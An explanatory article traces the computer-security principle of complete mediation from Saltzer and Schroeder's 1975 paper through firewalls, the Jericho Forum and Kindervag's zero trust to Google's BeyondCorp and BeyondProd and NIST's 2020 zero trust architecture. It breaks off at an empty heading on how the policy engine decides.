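# Zero trust architecture and the principle of complete mediation

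## What does complete mediation require, and why did company networks do without it?

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that a system should check every access to every object for authority. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published it in 1975. Zero trust architecture is a much newer way to run company networks, in which being on the network is not enough for a person or machine to be trusted. The system decides whether to allow each request, or each short run of requests, based on information about the person and the device and on the company's rules.

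Through the 1990s and 2000s, most companies ran their networks like an office building where a guard checks badges at the front door and every room past the lobby is open. Zero trust tries to put a guard at every room. People in the field disagree about whether this restores the 1975 principle of complete mediation or renames what careful administrators were already doing. A newer difficulty is that companies now give access to AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as database queries, with limited human supervision. A network can confirm an agent's identity without establishing whose instructions the agent is following.

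### The 1975 paragraph

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems". According to Richard Smith (2012), the tutorial grew out of an article Saltzer had written about Multics, an early time-sharing system. Many people used one large time-sharing computer at once, so its designers had to keep users out of one another's files while still letting them share some. Saltzer and Schroeder also pictured a wall around each object that needs separate protection, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Complete mediation is the third of their eight design principles, and they called it the "primary underpinning" of a protection system. Their one short paragraph on it contains five requirements.

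"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" states the principle of complete mediation as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The first requirement is therefore to check every access, including indirect ones. Suppose a payroll file sits on a shared computer and only Maria, a payroll clerk, may read it. The system checks the name of anyone who opens the file. But when Maria prints it, the printing program leaves a readable copy in a queue that has no check. Other users can then read the salaries there, even though the check on the file worked.

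Saltzer and Schroeder then extended the checking beyond normal operation to "initialization, recovery, shutdown, and maintenance". Suppose the computer crashes overnight and an operator restores the payroll file from a backup tape. If the restoring program brings back the contents without the list of permitted readers, everyone can read the file until somebody notices. The second requirement, checking in all phases of operation, is easy to forget because people mostly test a system while it is running normally.

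The third requirement is reliable identification of the source of each request, because a permission check is only as reliable as the name it checks. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) called for a "foolproof" method. If the system accepts any request with Maria's name on it, a colleague who types her name can read the salaries, even though the system has applied its list of permitted readers correctly.

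The last two requirements concern speed. Checking takes time, so designers like to check once and remember the answer. When Maria opens the payroll file, the system might check the list and then let her program read ten thousand records without checking again. The fourth requirement is that designers be skeptical of any proposal to rely on remembered answers, though Saltzer and Schroeder did not forbid the practice.

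The fifth is stricter and requires the system to systematically update whatever it remembered when authority changes. If Maria moves to the sales department at noon and the file's owner removes her from the list, the program she started at 11:55 should stop receiving records too. The revocation delay is the time between the withdrawal of authority and the point at which the system refuses requests. It is probably the most useful single number to ask for about any system that remembers its decisions.

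Elsewhere in the paper, Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that revoking access is awkward while somebody is using the file. Letting Maria finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file holds something sensitive. Cutting her off at once may severely disrupt her work, and could damage a payroll file by leaving an update half finished. They concluded that how permissions can be changed matters at least as much as the permissions themselves. In 2012 Smith was still asking what should happen if permissions change after a program has opened a file. He thought that ignoring the change might be efficient but carried major risks, especially for long-running processes spread over several machines.

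A design can miss one of the five requirements and still be acceptable. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". A departure from one is a symptom of possible trouble, and somebody should review the design until satisfied that the trouble is under control or unimportant. By that standard, a network that remembers its decisions for an hour has not failed, but its designers should explain what can go wrong during that hour.

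### The parts of a check

A check has two parts. Authentication establishes who or what is asking, and authorization decides whether it may have what it asks for. In *IAB Workshop Report*, the record of an Internet Architecture Board meeting, Braden, Clark and colleagues (1994) wanted to keep the two separate. They thought one organisation should be able to vouch for a user's identity to another, but a service local to the resource should decide what that user may do.

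*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), later guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the component that decides whether to allow an access the policy decision point. The policy enforcement point stands in the path of the request and carries out the decision. The area behind the enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, where nobody checks anything further. The guidance compares this zone to an airport boarding area, where passengers, staff and aircrew mix after passing the security checkpoint and all count as trusted. Because a checkpoint cannot apply rules beyond the spot where it stands, the zone should be as small as possible, which means moving the checkpoint closer to the resource.

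Most systems do not repeat the whole procedure for each request. A successful check opens a session, a period of continued access. Often the system also issues an access token, a digital credential that records the decision, and the user's software presents it with later requests. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, like a cloakroom ticket. Sessions and access tokens are both remembered decisions in the sense used in the 1975 paper.

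Computer scientists call the ideal version of this a reference monitor, a component that checks requests for objects against the access rules before letting them through. It must run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse completely.

On a single time-shared computer, a designer could get reasonably close to that ideal by putting the access check in the operating system, since requests for files already went through it. A company with thousands of computers, each with its own operating system and administrator, some more careful than others, has no such common point for checking requests. The closest equivalent is where its network connects to the outside.

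### One wall around everything

A firewall controls traffic between a company's network and the outside. In its basic form, it compares each packet of data arriving or leaving with a set of rules about source, destination and type of service, then forwards the packet or drops it. For employees elsewhere, companies added the virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that carries a remote computer's traffic to the inside of the firewall. The computer is then treated much as if it were in the office. This arrangement, in which the firewall checks traffic at the boundary and machines inside largely trust one another, is called the perimeter model.

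Engineers knew they were giving up security on individual machines. In July 1992 a newsgroup poster at Columbia University complained that a site behind a firewall was too lazy to improve the security of its own machines. Vernon Schryver (1992) answered that many commercial companies had thousands of machines with minimal security between them, and that firewalls let people do the jobs they were paid for without spending so much time "fiddling" with security. Schryver was only one engineer, but the 1994 workshop reached much the same view. Braden and colleagues described firewalls as a reaction to an administrative problem, "configuring a large number of host systems for good security", and said that solving it would make firewalls mostly unnecessary.

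They also pointed out that the best-defended machine in an organisation gets nothing from a firewall except a slower and less reliable connection, while a badly kept machine benefits greatly because the firewall gives it the best protection the organisation has. Firewalls therefore made sense for large organisations with many badly kept machines, as most had in 1994. *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure*, NIST's introduction to firewalls (Wack and Carnahan, 1994), also argued for them on cost, since a site could install its extra security software once, on the firewall, instead of on every computer, and could keep using convenient but insecure file-sharing services internally.

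The trade-off worked best when machines and staff were in one place. The receptionist and the door lock handled part of the authentication. The network's edge roughly followed the building's walls, and few links crossed it, so an administrator could monitor most of the ways an outsider might get in by watching those links.

Once inside a company network, an attacker looks for the weakest machine, breaks into it, and uses it to reach the next. Wack and Carnahan described several ways of doing this. Many Unix computers let a user log in from another machine without a password if that machine was on their list of trusted machines, so an intruder who captured one account could get into others. An intruder could also install a program that recorded passing traffic and pick out the passwords, which common programs sent unencrypted. In the months before the guide appeared, intruders had done so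 on potentially thousands of systems across the Internet. File servers often recognised a computer only by its network address, so an attacker inside the building could, after hours, give a PC the name and address of a colleague's machine and request the files.

Security engineers call this sideways progress lateral movement. None of these steps has to cross the firewall, and each can look like ordinary traffic between two office computers. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that once attackers breach a perimeter their further movement is "unhindered", and they counted it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. "Unhindered" is a little strong, because machines inside a perimeter usually have their own passwords and file permissions. Some individual computers still practiced complete mediation, but the network as a whole did not. The firewall checked only traffic that crossed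 the boundary and mostly judged the source by its address, while being inside the network served as a remembered access decision that never expired.

Smith concluded from such arrangements that the principle was sensible but obsolete. He wrote that modern network security had "nibbled to death" complete mediation, because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each inspect part of the traffic and no single point can decide completely and accurately what to let through. This is a good argument against relying on one checkpoint at the network's edge to make every decision, but a weaker one against checking access at each object, as Saltzer and Schroeder had described.

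### From the black core to "zero trust"

The network perimeter had critics from the start. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace the standard image of it to Bill Cheswick, who in 1990 described the gateway he had set up at AT&T as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". Cheswick meant this as a caution and mentioned the risk from insiders. Critics at the 1994 workshop used nearly the same words and added that firewalls created a false sense of security. Defenders replied that a firewall was an additional safeguard and no substitute for careful management inside the network. After 2000, large organisations began planning to operate without a dependable perimeter.

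One of them was the US Defense Department, which wanted to join its many networks into a single Global Information Grid that would reach units in the field. Its *GIG Architectural Vision* (2007) defined a "black core" as a set of components among which all traffic is encrypted end to end ("black" is military usage for encrypted). The planners expected this to help the department move from protecting the perimeter to protecting individual transactions. Such encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the traffic but does not control who may open which file, and the planners listed access control for each transaction as a separate technology they still needed. Defense One's *Building a protective black core for the Global Information Grid* (2009) reported that the black core was still a goal two years later and quoted an official, who asked for anonymity, as saying that technical issues stood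 in the way.

The second group were security chiefs at Royal Mail, the chemicals firm ICI, BP, Standard Chartered Bank and other companies, mostly in Britain. They founded the Jericho Forum in 2003 and began to publicise its case in 2004. They used the word "de-perimeterisation", after a term that Jon Measham of Royal Mail had coined in a 2001 research paper. Spencer and Pizio interviewed four of the founders, whose complaints were practical. Oil companies had staff working on other firms' premises and contractors who needed to reach systems inside. Paul Simmonds, who had run security at AstraZeneca, recalled 137,000 active addresses within the corporate perimeter and some 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. He had argued in 2004 that a wall with that many holes was really a sieve. Simmonds and his colleagues proposed to shrink the perimeter until it enclosed a single asset, at which point,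 he said, no perimeter remains. Access would then be checked at each asset, as complete mediation requires.

The Jericho Forum's eleven "commandments" of May 2007 turned this into rules. Boundary firewalls might still provide basic protection, but individual systems and data would have to protect themselves, and protection is generally easier closer to the asset. Several of the rules overlap with the 1975 requirements. People, processes and technology must have declared levels of trust before any transaction takes place, the controls also cover administrators' access, and access rights have "a temporal component". That last phrase is the commandments' only provision on remembered decisions, and they set no limit on how long a withdrawn right may remain in effect.

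In October 2013 the group held a celebration in London, and Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced on behalf of its parent organisation, The Open Group, that the group would "declare success" and close. They meant that security people had changed how they thought, not that companies had taken their perimeters down.

By then the idea had another name, zero trust. *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), from ISC2, the professional association for security specialists, gives the usual account, which traces the term to a 2010 report by John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In their short history, Rose and colleagues put the black core and the Jericho Forum before Kindervag. Spencer and Pizio treat the black core, a military project, as running parallel to the Forum, so the list does not show each one leading to the next. The link from the Forum to Kindervag is firmer, because he credited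 the Forum in an endnote.

A firewall typically has one port labeled "trusted" and another labeled "untrusted". In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) argued that nobody can say any longer which cable belongs in which port, and proposed treating all traffic as untrusted. He based this approach on three concepts: companies should secure access to every resource regardless of location, give each user the least privilege the job needs and enforce that strictly, and inspect and log all traffic, internal as well as external.

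His leading example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. The job gave Cummings access to clients' passwords and subscription codes. Before leaving in 2000, he set up a laptop to download credit reports automatically, and his partners used it until 2002. They stole about 30,000 identities, causing direct losses of at least $2.7 million, before Ford's credit arm, a customer, noticed. Kindervag told the story as a warning about insiders. It illustrates the fifth requirement of 1975 at least as well, because Cummings lost his authority when he left but the systems kept supplying reports for two years. If the laptop used the clients' codes, as seems likely, closing his own account would not have stopped the downloads.

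Spencer and Pizio found little in Kindervag's report that was new to anyone who had followed the Jericho Forum, apart from the image of networks as trusting or untrusting, which sold the idea very well. But the report differs from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper in two respects. Saltzer and Schroeder asked for foolproof identification, whereas Kindervag held that identity in computer systems is "ultimately unknowable", since addresses are easy to copy and a person can give up a password at gunpoint. He therefore relied on watching what users do after they get in. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording break-ins could replace preventing them, because a clever attacker can alter the record. Kindervag also thought it impractical for a large organisation to put monitoring controls on every application, and preferred to inspect the network that all of them share.

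Kindervag left the architecture for a later report, so his first one did not specify which component makes each decision or how long an approval lasts. After the 2009 intrusion known as Operation Aurora, Google had to settle both questions in BeyondCorp, a system for its own staff.

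## How does Google's BeyondCorp check a request?

Google's employees use BeyondCorp to reach the company's internal applications. It checks each request against what Google knows about the person and the computer, and gives no extra trust to requests from inside a Google office. In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its corporate systems, in which the intruders stole intellectual property. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, disclosed the attack in *A new approach to China* (2010) and reported that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted. The attackers seem to have been after the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but they apparently got into only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details and no message text. Security people call the campaign Operation Aurora.

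Drummond wrote that Google had already improved its architecture in response, but did not say how. The link to BeyondCorp comes from a security vendor's web page, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, which dates the project from Aurora. In Google's first article on the system, *BeyondCorp* (2014), Ward and Beyer did not name the attack and wrote only that Google's experience had shown that trust in internal networks was misplaced. The timing is consistent with that link, because Hunter King had been a lead engineer on the project for seven years when King, Janosko and colleagues published a later article, also called *BeyondCorp* (2018), so work was under way by about 2011.

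Ward and Beyer recommended building applications on the assumption that an internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. Google therefore put its internal applications on the public internet. Each has a public address that leads to an access proxy, a server that forwards only the requests that pass a check. Engineers go through the same proxy whether they are in a coffee shop or at headquarters. Inside Google's buildings, staff laptops join an "unprivileged" network that connects to the internet and a few basic services.

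Google's articles are very clear about which component makes each decision and vaguer about how long an approval lasts.

### One request, step by step

Ward and Beyer describe an engineer who opens an internal application for reading, discussing and submitting source code. The engineer needs a managed device, one that Google bought and administers. Each managed device has a certificate, a digital identity document paired with a secret key that stays on the machine, which the machine uses to prove that the certificate is its own. Google issues certificates only to devices that its inventory lists correctly. The proxy uses the certificate to find the device's inventory record, but the certificate alone doesn't grant access.

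1. The engineer enters the application's address. The browser reaches the access proxy, and the laptop presents its certificate.
2. The proxy does not yet know who is using the laptop, so it sends the browser to Google's login page. The engineer gives a password and a second proof of identity, and the login system issues a short-lived access token.
3. The browser returns to the proxy with the token. The proxy can now identify both the device and the user.
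4. The access control engine, which NIST would call the policy decision point, applies the rules for this application. The user must belong to the engineering group and have a high enough trust level. The laptop must be a managed device in good standing, also with a high enough trust level. If any condition fails, the proxy refuses the request.
5. If they all hold, the proxy removes the user's credential from the request.
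6. The proxy forwards the request to the application's own servers (the "back end") over an encrypted link on which each side proves its identity to the other.
7. The application makes any finer checks of its own and answers.

When the engineer clicks on something else, the token lets them continue without logging in again, but step 4 still runs again. Ward and Beyer wrote that the engine makes this check "on every request".

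*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) gives the reasons for steps 5 and 6. If the proxy passed on the engineer's credential, a compromised back end could send it back through the proxy and impersonate the engineer elsewhere. Removing the credential also prevents unexpected cookies from interfering with an application's own login.

Step 6 guards against requests that bypass the proxy. An application that relies on the proxy's checks has to know that a request came from the proxy. Otherwise, anyone who could reach the application's servers directly could send a request labeled as approved. Google built LOAS (Low Overhead Authentication System) for this link. Because the application can trust what arrives over the link, the proxy can also attach facts such as the device's trust level, and the application can show less detail to a less trusted device.

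### What Google knows about the laptop

The laptop's trust level comes from an inventory that Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues described in *BeyondCorp* (2016). The inventory collected data from more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Some of the data are observations, such as the operating system version, the installed software and the result of the last security scan. Staff enter the rest by hand, including the device's owner.

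Merging all this into one record per machine was hard. The purchasing system may identify a laptop by its serial number, the disk encryption system by the serial number of its hard drive, and the network by the address of its network card. Repair staff also move parts between laptops, and people mistype numbers. Osborn and colleagues warned that mismatched records for a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they need.

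A program called the Trust Inferer reads the merged record and assigns the device a trust tier. To reach a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, Google's management software, the latest security patches and consistent data from every source. Each application has a minimum tier, so a laptop that lacks some minor patches may drop to a middle tier and lose access to some business applications. A laptop without a critical patch may reach only the services that can repair it, and Google can block a stolen laptop entirely. The Trust Inferer also reassesses a device that stops sending updates.

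Google works out the tier before any request arrives. This keeps requests fast and lets all the gateways use the same data. It also lets Google act against a device that is not connected. When researchers found the Stagefright flaws in Android, Google denied access to potentially vulnerable devices before they sent any requests.

The engine applies its rules to every request, but it relies partly on stored information because it does not examine the laptop each time. Google keeps this information fairly current. Osborn and colleagues reported that a change typically reached the gateways in less than a second. Some data sources cannot send updates, however, so the inventory has to check them periodically, and a change might take several minutes to register.

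Osborn and colleagues wrote that credentials expire sooner on more trusted devices, because Google wants more frequent proof that the user is present when a device can access sensitive data. The remembered login is harder to judge because neither they nor Ward and Beyer gave its lifetime in minutes or hours.

An attacker can also control a laptop that looks healthy. King and colleagues called Google's computers "the new perimeter" and wrote that advanced attackers try to reuse the trust in a device or the credentials on it. If malicious software takes over the engineer's browser while the laptop still looks healthy, the software's requests carry the right certificate and token, so the proxy has little basis for refusing them. Google therefore puts much of its effort into keeping such software off its machines and removing trust from any machine that starts behaving maliciously.

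### The rules, and who checks the details

Google wrote a small language for access rules. Global rules apply to every application, such as a rule that stops low-tier devices from submitting source code. Service rules apply to one application and usually concern its users, such as a rule that admits a particular group of vendors.

The engine reads the rules in order and applies the first one that matches, as many firewalls do. Suppose an early rule refuses a group of people whose access Google has withdrawn, and a later rule admits engineers to the code review application. An engineer dismissed this morning matches the early rule, so the engine never reaches the later one. If the order were reversed, the engineer would still get in. Cittadini and colleagues acknowledged that one rule can keep another from applying in this way, but found that the security team could reason about the lists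 fairly easily.

One central team could not write the rules for every application, so the people who run an application write its part of the configuration. They can put a new service behind the proxy in minutes. Tests catch their obvious mistakes, but Cittadini and colleagues expected some logic errors to reach live systems and recommended being able to reverse a rule change quickly.

The proxy's rules are coarse. They can distinguish between applications, and between parts of an application that have different web addresses, but they cannot easily determine whether user A may modify record B. Cittadini and colleagues thought the application should decide that. In their experience, combining a coarse check at the proxy with a fine one at the back end gave "the best of both worlds", with little duplicated work.

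This split matters for the first of the 1975 requirements, checking every access to every object. Suppose Maria, the payroll clerk from the earlier example, used the payroll application through such a proxy. The proxy could confirm on every request that she belongs to the finance group and is using a healthy laptop, but the application would have to check whether she may open her manager's salary record. If its programmers left out that check, everyone in finance could open the record, even though the proxy checked every request.

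As far as its published accounts show, Google did not force its programmers to add such checks. Gonçalves and O'Malley (2019) wrote in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* that most services that had enforced their own access control switched to relying on BeyondCorp for user and group checks. Google then "encouraged" the teams to build finer controls using information that the proxy passes along. BeyondCorp checks every request to a service behind the proxy, but complete mediation at the level of individual records depends on each application.

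### What worked

The clearest success in the articles is Google's response to a security hole in third-party plugins that came with its Chrome browser. Attackers could exploit such a hole before most users had updated, so Google added a high-priority global rule that sent anyone with an out-of-date Chrome to a page of update instructions. The rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes, and Cittadini and colleagues reported that the number of vulnerable browsers fell very quickly, though they gave no figures. If each application had still had its own access rules, Google would have had to change every application or wait for employees to update.

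The proxy also keeps a single log of all the requests that pass through it. Each entry records the user, the device, the response and enough detail to reconstruct the decision. Investigators can therefore trace what a stolen laptop requested without collecting records from hundreds of applications.

*BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reported that the proxy served about 12 million "access denied" pages a day, which is not a count of attacks. Even an experienced engineer might need several minutes to find the cause of one refusal, so Google built a website that shows employees why they were refused and how to fix the problem. Because an explanation such as "you must belong to this group" would also help an intruder, the website has its own access rules and hides some details from less trusted users and devices.

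All of this evidence comes from Google's own staff. Osborn and colleagues believed that BeyondCorp had substantially improved Google's security, but they gave no count of intrusions before and after. The 30-minute rule is good evidence that Google can change its decisions quickly across the company, but weaker evidence of how many attackers the system stops.

### Where the checking is partial

Remote desktop software, which shows an employee the screen of a distant computer, would be sluggish if every mouse movement went through the proxy. Google therefore has the proxy authorize the start of each session, and the two computers then communicate without it. This relies on a remembered decision, which is the risk described in the fourth requirement. Cittadini and colleagues considered the arrangement very successful because users incur the proxy's overhead only once per session. They described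 no further check during the session, so a person whose access Google withdraws at noon might keep a session that began at 11:55.

Some requests carry no user credential. The proxy can turn off user authentication for a program that fetches security updates in the background, because no one is at the keyboard. This weakens the third requirement, reliable identification of the source, although the risk is probably small for security updates.

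*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes another exception to the third requirement. Some applications could not present a device certificate. Google let some of their traffic through the proxy without one if it came from the new office network, because a device had to show its certificate to join that network. The paper calls this temporary, but it still created a small perimeter, in which being on the network was accepted as proof of identity.

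Google handles the fifth requirement, updating remembered decisions when authority changes, through the inventory. If it suspects that someone has copied a laptop's secret key, it lowers the laptop's tier there, so the engine refuses the laptop's requests. Certificates are usually cancelled by adding them to a revocation list, which servers consult before they accept a certificate, but Google decided to ignore these lists.

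This protects Google even if a thief steals the key that signs all its certificates. The thief could produce certificates that look valid, but the proxy would not trust them because the inventory has no record of the devices. Cittadini and colleagues conceded that the major disadvantage is additional delay, since the change has to travel through the inventory to the proxy. They thought a fast track between the two would solve this fairly easily.

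The technical delay may be the smaller part of the problem. If a thief takes a laptop from a car at six in the evening and its owner reports the loss at nine the next morning, the report is fifteen hours late, and the inventory then takes only seconds or minutes to process it. King and colleagues described a simple remedy for at least some of the reporting delay, which is to require employees to report a lost laptop before they can get a new one.

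The proxy also keeps local copies, or snapshots, of the data it needs so it can keep working when a data source fails. The fourth requirement applies here too. If Google removes someone from a group during such a failure, the proxy may keep using a snapshot that still lists that person as a member. Cittadini and colleagues wrote that the system takes snapshots periodically, but gave no limit on how old a snapshot can get before the proxy stops relying on it.

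The second requirement is checking in all phases of operation, including recovery. If the proxy breaks and engineers can reach the repair tools only through the proxy, nobody can repair it. Google therefore built repair paths that do not depend on the proxy. Osborn and colleagues added that a very small group of maintainers can rebuild the inventory from a log of past changes and push emergency changes to the access policy. Some such path is unavoidable, but each one lets people bypass the normal check, and the 2016 articles do not explain what guards it.

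Google's engineers gave a reason for each of these departures from the 1975 requirements, and most of the reasons are good. An outside reviewer would still want some numbers, above all how long a remote desktop session may last and how old a snapshot may be.

### Moving the company across

Google replaced its old network gradually. Osborn and colleagues described a first stage in which the new access rules copied the old ones, which were based on network address. Google applied the new rules only to untrusted devices and left access from the privileged office network unchanged. It replaced the address rules with trust tiers as the inventory improved.

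Peck and colleagues built a second, restricted office network in its final form and moved devices onto it. A laptop on this network could reach internal servers only through gateways that checked its requests. They had considered blocking applications one at a time on the old network, but thought this too hard to coordinate and too risky for people's work.

To find out which laptops were ready to move to the restricted network, Google installed a program on employees' machines that compared their traffic with that network's rules. At first the program only recorded the traffic that the network would have blocked. In the plan that Ward and Beyer described, a device qualified for the next stage when more than 99.9% of its traffic had complied for 30 days. Once compliance passed 99.99%, the program could start blocking non-compliant traffic. After another successful 30 days, the device was a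 strong candidate for the move. Employees could switch the blocking off if it stopped them working.

Through the monitoring, Google found some surprises, including services it had supposedly shut down that were still running with no clear purpose. Shared file servers were a larger obstacle, because their protocol lacked strong encryption and authentication. Google moved most users' files to local disks with cloud backup. Some engineering design programs depended so heavily on the old servers that they needed special solutions.

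Peck and colleagues reported that the automatic process moved more than half of Google's devices within a year. The preparation took much longer, as Google needed years to require a certificate for every office connection and several more before it could use trust tiers to assign devices to networks. It later moved whole sites by default, exempting people whose jobs depended on incompatible software. BeyondCorp's share of the issues reaching technical support fell from 0.8% initially to 0.3%.

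Google also reduced the use of its VPN. If an employee went 45 days without using the VPN for anything that BeyondCorp could not provide, an automatic email warned that VPN access would end in 30 days. Access then expired unless the employee used the VPN for something that needed it. Few companies withdraw permissions this systematically, and the practice follows the 1975 advice on keeping access rights current.

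### The exceptions that stayed

By 2019, Google had a clearer idea of what would not fit BeyondCorp. Gonçalves and O'Malley listed traffic that does not use web protocols, traffic that cannot tolerate delay, and the networks that administrators use for maintenance and emergencies. They expected that some privileged networking would always be needed to maintain the network and provide access during failures.

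Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues (2023) described the exceptions more frankly in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust*. Full-time employees could grant themselves permission to stay on the old privileged network by choosing from a list of incompatible tasks. The restricted network also had what the engineers called "holes" for printers, direct remote logins between machines, and the chat servers that staff use in emergencies. These holes let traffic through whoever the user was, so they did not meet the first requirement, that every access be covered. They lasted much longer than planned.

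After the early success, managers lost interest and the remaining work was underfunded. Google turned off the analysis that had shown which applications were causing problems. The number of people with exceptions grew, and the BeyondCorp team knew less and less about what those people needed. Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that exceptions should at least expire and require renewal.

When the pandemic sent employees home in 2020, those who depended on the privileged network could not reach it, because it existed only in Google's offices. Many moved to the old VPN, which Gonçalves and colleagues called a compromise because it still trusts a computer for being on a particular network. But each kind of traffic the VPN allowed had known owners, and Google could now withdraw these employees' access to the privileged network, provided they kept using the VPN when they returned to the office.

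Google also built a narrower VPN that connects each user only to a set list of servers. Google closed the three holes by moving printing to a cloud service, sending remote logins through a proxy, and putting the emergency chat servers behind the BeyondCorp proxy. Some uses of the old VPN remained in June 2023. Gonçalves and colleagues warned that newer VPN-like systems still give less detailed control than a web proxy, and that a company may end up trusting the new network just as it trusted the old one.

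### Checks between services

BeyondCorp checks requests from an employee's computer to an internal application. Behind that application, dozens of other programs may exchange data. Gonçalves and O'Malley wrote in 2019 that traffic between servers in Google's data centers did not necessarily rely on BeyondCorp. If nothing else checked that traffic, the data center would be one large implicit trust zone.

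Google's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd*, published in the same year, describes BeyondProd, the company's zero trust method for production (the live systems that serve users). Each service has its own cryptographic identity, which does not depend on the machine or network address where it runs. The owner of a service can list the other services that may call it.

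Checking a service's identity is not enough to protect an individual user's data. Google's infrastructure security overview gives the example of Gmail requesting a user's address book from the Contacts service. Gmail has a legitimate reason to make such requests, so Contacts has to accept them. But if Contacts checked only that the caller was Gmail, Gmail could retrieve any user's contacts at any time, and so could an attacker who controlled it.

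Google uses a short-lived ticket to identify the user. When a user opens Gmail, a central identity service verifies the login and gives Gmail a ticket for that user. Gmail sends the ticket with its request to Contacts, which can then return only that user's address book. If answering the request involves further services, each one passes the ticket on.

According to Google's description of BeyondProd, a storage service releases data only if the calling service has a valid, unrevoked certificate and permission to call the storage service and present tickets. The ticket must also be valid, and the user named in it must have the right to see the requested data. When a request passes through a chain of services, each one checks the request it receives.

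This comes closer to the 1975 principle than the employee proxy does, because the last check happens beside the data and is specific to the user. Google ties the certificate to a name, a machine that started up with approved software, and a program whose code a second engineer reviewed. However, Google states that not every part of its infrastructure uses all these technologies, and that its cloud services typically manage access to one another without user tickets. It also still defends the edge of its network, mainly against attempts to overwhelm its servers with traffic.

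Google also reports, in its account of how it protects production services, that most staff can no longer log in to production machines directly. They send commands through "safe proxies", which allow a defined set of operations and require a second person's approval for risky ones. An engineer who needs broader powers can ask for temporary membership of a privileged role, typically for less than a day, which limits how long a remembered decision can last.

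The same account partly answers the question about recovery that the 2016 articles left open. If a failure locks everyone out, an engineer may log in to a production machine without the colleague's approval that is normally required. Google stores the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything the engineer does.

As of 2026, Google had last updated these accounts of production security in May and June 2024, and they carry a notice that its systems may change. The 2023 article appears to be the latest in the BeyondCorp series. Google does not seem to have published anything since on whether the last employees have stopped using the old VPN.

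## What does NIST's zero trust architecture specify?

In August 2020 NIST published *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), which describes zero trust in general rather than one company's system, such as BeyondCorp. Rose and colleagues wrote it for people who plan security at civilian federal agencies, and private companies may follow it voluntarily. NIST does not seem to have revised it since, as its catalogue still listed the 2020 edition on December 2, 2026.

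NIST's 2020 guidance defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the company treats as already compromised. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that the task needs. The ideas are meant to "minimize uncertainty" in these decisions, because nobody can remove it completely. A zero trust architecture is a company's plan for applying the ideas, including its components, work processes and access rules. A company can therefore buy parts of an architecture but not all of it, and when NIST surveyed vendors for the guidance, it found none that sold every part.

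The words "per-request" in this definition are stricter than much of what follows it.

### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets. In plain words, they are:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect. This includes small devices that send in data and software that the company rents online.
2. The company secures all communication, wherever it comes from. A request from inside the office must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
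3. The company grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege needed. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.
4. The rules take current conditions into account. These include who is asking, with which software and on what device, and may include the time, the place and the person's recent behaviour.
5. The company monitors the condition of every device that it owns or that connects to its resources. It may restrict or refuse a device with known flaws.
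6. Authentication and authorization take place before access begins, and the company keeps reassessing trust afterwards.
7. The company collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its rules.

Under the fourth tenet of NIST's zero trust architecture, access rules can depend on network location, among other factors. For example, a company could reasonably refuse payroll requests from abroad. But the second tenet rules out trusting a request just because it comes from the company's own network.

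The first tenet comes close to the "every object" of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle, but their principle applied to things like individual files, whereas a resource in the NIST text can be a whole database. A company can therefore protect every resource on its list and still rely on a database's own checks to protect the records inside it.

Rose and colleagues set no minimum for compliance with the tenets. They call them "the ideal goal" and accept that a given plan may not fully implement all of them. They also exclude anonymous visitors to a public website from the tenets, because a company cannot impose its rules on strangers' computers.

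### One request through the components

Rose and colleagues divide the policy decision point into two parts. The policy engine decides whether to allow access. The policy administrator carries out that decision by signaling the policy enforcement point to open or close the connection.

Suppose Maria, the payroll clerk, is working at home on a company laptop and wants to use the payroll database. NIST uses a very similar example.

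1. A program on the laptop, called a device agent, takes her request and sends it to the policy administrator.
2. The administrator passes the request to the policy engine.
3. The engine runs its "trust algorithm", the procedure that turns information about the request into a decision, and logs the result.
4. If the answer is yes, the administrator sets up a channel between the device agent and a gateway in front of the database. It may send them a network address and a temporary key for encrypting the traffic.
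5. The agent and the gateway connect, and Maria starts work.
6. The administrator closes the channel when she finishes. It can also close it early, for example if the session times out or she fails a later identity check.

The first four steps and the last use the control plane, a set of connections reserved for managing access. Maria's payroll data travels separately, on the data plane. Ordinary laptops and databases cannot reach the control plane directly, so an attacker who takes over a server should not be able to send commands to the gateways.

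Two of NIST's network requirements relate to the first requirement of the 1975 principle of complete mediation, that every access be checked. Resources should be reachable only through an enforcement point, and all business traffic should pass through at least one. NIST exempts some basic services, such as the servers that translate names into network addresses.

Separating the engine from the administrator makes it easier to see that deciding to allow a session and keeping it open are separate jobs. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, argued in *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* that the split adds no value and can cause confusion, since an older standard already had a single decision point. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some products combine the two components.

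### How the engine decides

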